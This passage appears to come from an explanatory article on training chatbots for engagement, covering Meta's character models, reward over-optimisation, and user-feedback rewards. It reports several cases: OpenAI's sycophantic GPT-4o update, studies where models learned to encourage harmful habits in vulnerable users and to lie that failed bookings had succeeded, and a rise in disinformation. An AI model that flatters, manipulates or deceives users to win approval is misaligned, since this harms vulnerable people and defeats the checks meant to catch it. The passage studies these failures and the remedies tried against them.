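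Some of the improvement came from images rather than better text. Version 9 let users ask for images, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone, about as much as the version's total gain. Version 10 could also send images without being asked, and Nie and colleagues describe this as the main reason for its gain.

### No test of a prompted model alone

All of these A/B tests compared one trained version with another, and every version also had a prompt describing its character. No group of users got an unmodified Llama or a commercial model with a well-written prompt.

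In the closest comparison, made before the launch, annotators chose between replies from Meta's versions and replies from GPT-4o. They preferred Meta's model 37.4% of the time for version 3 and 46.2% for version 7, so they still chose GPT-4o slightly more often. Annotators' preferences may differ from users', and the team published no such comparison for later versions, which may well have overtaken GPT-4o.

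The project is good evidence that repeated training can raise engagement in a real product, but it doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, a better prompt would have provided.

### Why one round was not enough

Meta couldn't keep using a single reward model indefinitely. The table shows how often each of its reward models agreed with annotators who were chatting with the characters themselves. Each column is a batch of comparisons from 2024, and chance agreement is 50%.

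| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

No reward model exceeded 55% accuracy on batches collected after its training data ended. Adding the new batch to the training data brought accuracy back above 60% without lowering it on older batches. Accuracy fell less for stored conversations that annotators only had to read, to about 56% to 62% on later batches.

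Disagreement between annotators explains some of the low scores. In a separate experiment, three people labelled each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on the pairs where all three agreed, but only from 59% to 60% when the test used one person's label chosen at random. But this disagreement can't explain why the same batch became easier once the training data included it. A likely reason is that each new generator has already stopped writing the replies that the old reward model scored badly. The replies that remain differ in ways the earlier comparisons didn't cover.

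The generator also needed recent conversations to train on. During reinforcement learning, it writes the next reply in stored conversations, which contain earlier replies from whichever version took part. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with older versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The average release gained about 7.5% in depth, so using recent conversations mattered as much as many of the other changes between versions.

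Recent conversations also contain the previous version's bad habits. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis couldn't earn a higher score. The generator's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier replies in the conversation. The team now cleans the stored conversations as well as the reward data.

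For training, the team favoured conversations where the scores of several sampled replies differed widely. Reward models learn only to compare replies to the same message, so their scores don't measure how difficult a conversation is. Long conversations get low scores regardless of how good the reply is, and selecting conversations with low scores would have included four times too many romantic and role-play conversations.

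### Version 12 and reward over-optimisation

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any release on users' conversations, 70.7%, but in the A/B test, engagement breadth was flat and engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

This is reward over-optimisation, which also appeared in Meta's advertising and marketing systems. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the true result usually improves at first and often gets worse only later in training. Let $d$ be the generator's distance from its starting point, $\hat{R}(d)$ its average score from the reward model and $R(d)$ the average true reward. Over-optimisation is the stage of training where

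$$\hat{R}'(d) > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad R'(d) < 0$$

Before the A/B test of version 12, there was already a warning sign in its win rate on internal conversations, which came from staff and contractors and where it scored only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the generator had adapted too closely to the user conversations used to train the reward model. They now treat a large gap between the user and internal win rates as a danger sign and try to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%.

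The evidence for the 65% limit is weak. Version 14 exceeded it, with a win rate of 68.1% on users' conversations, but had the largest gain in breadth of any release. Version 11 also exceeded it and did very well. The gap between the win rates separates version 12 from the others more clearly, since its gap was 27 points and the next largest was 11. But there was only one failure, so any rule that fits it could be a coincidence.

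Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested more systematically whether repeated rounds solve the problem. They replaced human raters with a simulated rater, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, so they could measure the "true" reward at every step. The generator had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained on had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the simulated rater compared new outputs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new generator.

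Over-optimisation became milder with each round but never disappeared, and results improved little after three rounds. The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the generator from the original SFT model each time. Generators that continued from the previous round's weights often couldn't recover once they had over-optimised. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was about as good as using the latest one, though it helped more when the reward models were larger.

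Meta's process follows both of the better choices, since it pools its comparisons and goes back to Llama 3.1 for each round of SFT. But its gains didn't flatten after three rounds, and the largest came in the fourth, sixth and seventh public releases. The simulated rater in the experiment had fixed tastes, whereas Meta's users and product kept changing, which may have left more to learn.

### Thumbs-up and replies as training signals

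Meta also had data on what users did after each reply. The team trained models to predict, among other things, whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. These predictions agreed fairly well with the main reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues decided not to use the predictions directly in reinforcement learning, because they found several biases that a generator could exploit.

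Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows, so the signal favours long answers over questions. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The share of positive reactions varies a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model can predict reactions from the type of conversation alone. A reaction may also reflect how the user felt about earlier messages.

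The team used the predictions only as an extra score when selecting replies for SFT. Chai had good results with similar signals, but it used best-of-4 sampling, which can make a reply at most four times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a small bias in the signal can come to dominate the output.

Another Meta team did train a chatbot directly on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can add to replies from the Meta AI assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but new users who gave more hearts were also somewhat more likely to come back in their second week. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the assistant, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts each version received.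 However, none of those versions had been trained on the heart score, so the correlation is little evidence of how reliable the score remains once a generator is trained to raise it.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three were rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. They differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, the smaller weight increased hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%, or roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. The replies also became more cheerful. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, while safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. Training too hard for hearts produced closing lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which fits the bias towards the ends of conversations that Nie and colleagues later found.

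Han and colleagues recommend the small weight as a compromise. It limits how much the model can gain by optimizing for hearts, but it doesn't correct the signal.

### Losses on other tasks

Meta's characters also got worse at some things that their users rarely ask for. Llama 3.1 scored 68.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but version 7 scored 50.5%. On MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, the score fell from 86.0% to 66.6%. Scores for general knowledge and primary-school maths fell much less. By version 14, the MATH score had partly recovered to 58.7%, but the MBPP score had dropped further, to 55.8%.

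A character on Instagram doesn't need to solve competition problems, so this trade-off may be acceptable. It would matter more for a general assistant.

Later versions stayed in character more reliably. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Nie and colleagues also report that general instruction-following rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, but the original Llama scored 87.5% on the same test, so the later versions were mostly regaining an ability that the early ones had lost.

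### When users reward the wrong thing

An A/B test can show that a reward model no longer predicts engagement, but not whether a chatbot raises engagement in ways that are bad for its users.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this reward probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, each of which had seemed beneficial by itself.

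The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

Users' approval was therefore part of both the training signal and the test, so the test was unlikely to reveal a problem with training for approval. *PRISM-X* found a milder version of the same pattern, in which tuned models were both more popular and more sycophantic.

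In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which is related to DPO but uses single ratings instead of pairs. Although the model began with Meta's safety training, within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

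In these first experiments, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice. With 2% vulnerable users, the average reward is

$$J(\pi) = 0.98\,J_{\text{others}}(\pi) + 0.02\,J_{\text{vulnerable}}(\pi)$$

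If the conversation shows which group a user belongs to, the model can treat the groups differently and maximise each group's term in the objective separately. A small group's low weight may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. An average over all users would hardly show the harm to that group.

The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including the vulnerable ones, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward harmful advice. It does show that a chatbot can learn to give such advice even when few users reward it.

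El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two texts, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the texts the audience chose. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

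With this variant, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the original model 57.5% of the time. The share containing disinformation, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The 188.6% increase reported in the abstract is accurate but makes disinformation sound more common than it was. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. For sales and elections, the gains and harms paired in the abstract come from different training runs.

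The harms were also less consistent when El and Zou described the audience by demographics instead of life stories. Misleading sales claims and populist language still increased by almost a fifth on average, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people judged only the sales pitches. They chose the trained Llama's pitch over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so training on a simulated audience can produce text that people prefer. But a simulated audience can't check facts, and El and Zou note that real users might punish false claims that it misses.

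Interviews and focus groups suggest that some users notice their chatbot agrees with them too much but still find the validation hard to resist. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a qualitative study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, several participants called their chatbot a "yes-man". One wished that it would "fight with me a little bit more". These comments don't show how common the experience is, but they suggest that what keeps people talking can differ from what they want when they think about it.

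### Attempts to limit the harm

Williams and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, adding safety data to the training mix. It barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. Even without the added safety data, the harmful models often scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests don't include the situations in which the models had learned to behave harmfully.

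They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This worked better in the therapy and political settings, where the harm was obvious. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to avoid bad ratings by talking users out of booking instead, which was harder to spot.

OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it decides on releases. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a release for bad behaviour even if the A/B test results are good. Slingshot AI applied a similar rule to prompts when it rejected one that had acceptable retention but made its chatbot more sycophantic. Such checks stop engagement from being the only criterion, though they don't change what the model is learning.

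Prompting was useful here too. Before the rollback was complete, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update, lists training and system prompts among the things the company planned to change.

It is also hard to decide what to penalise. *Position* (2026) argues that when labels reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with agreement. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, warn that some tests for sycophancy make the opposite mistake by counting validation and a positive tone as warning signs. Both are also features of receptive conversation, which helps people who disagree to listen to each other. In their experiment, people who compared replies with the same substance preferred the more receptive ones and expected users to be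 more willing to listen to them. A reward model that penalised every warm reply would therefore lose some harmless engagement and could make honest disagreement less persuasive.
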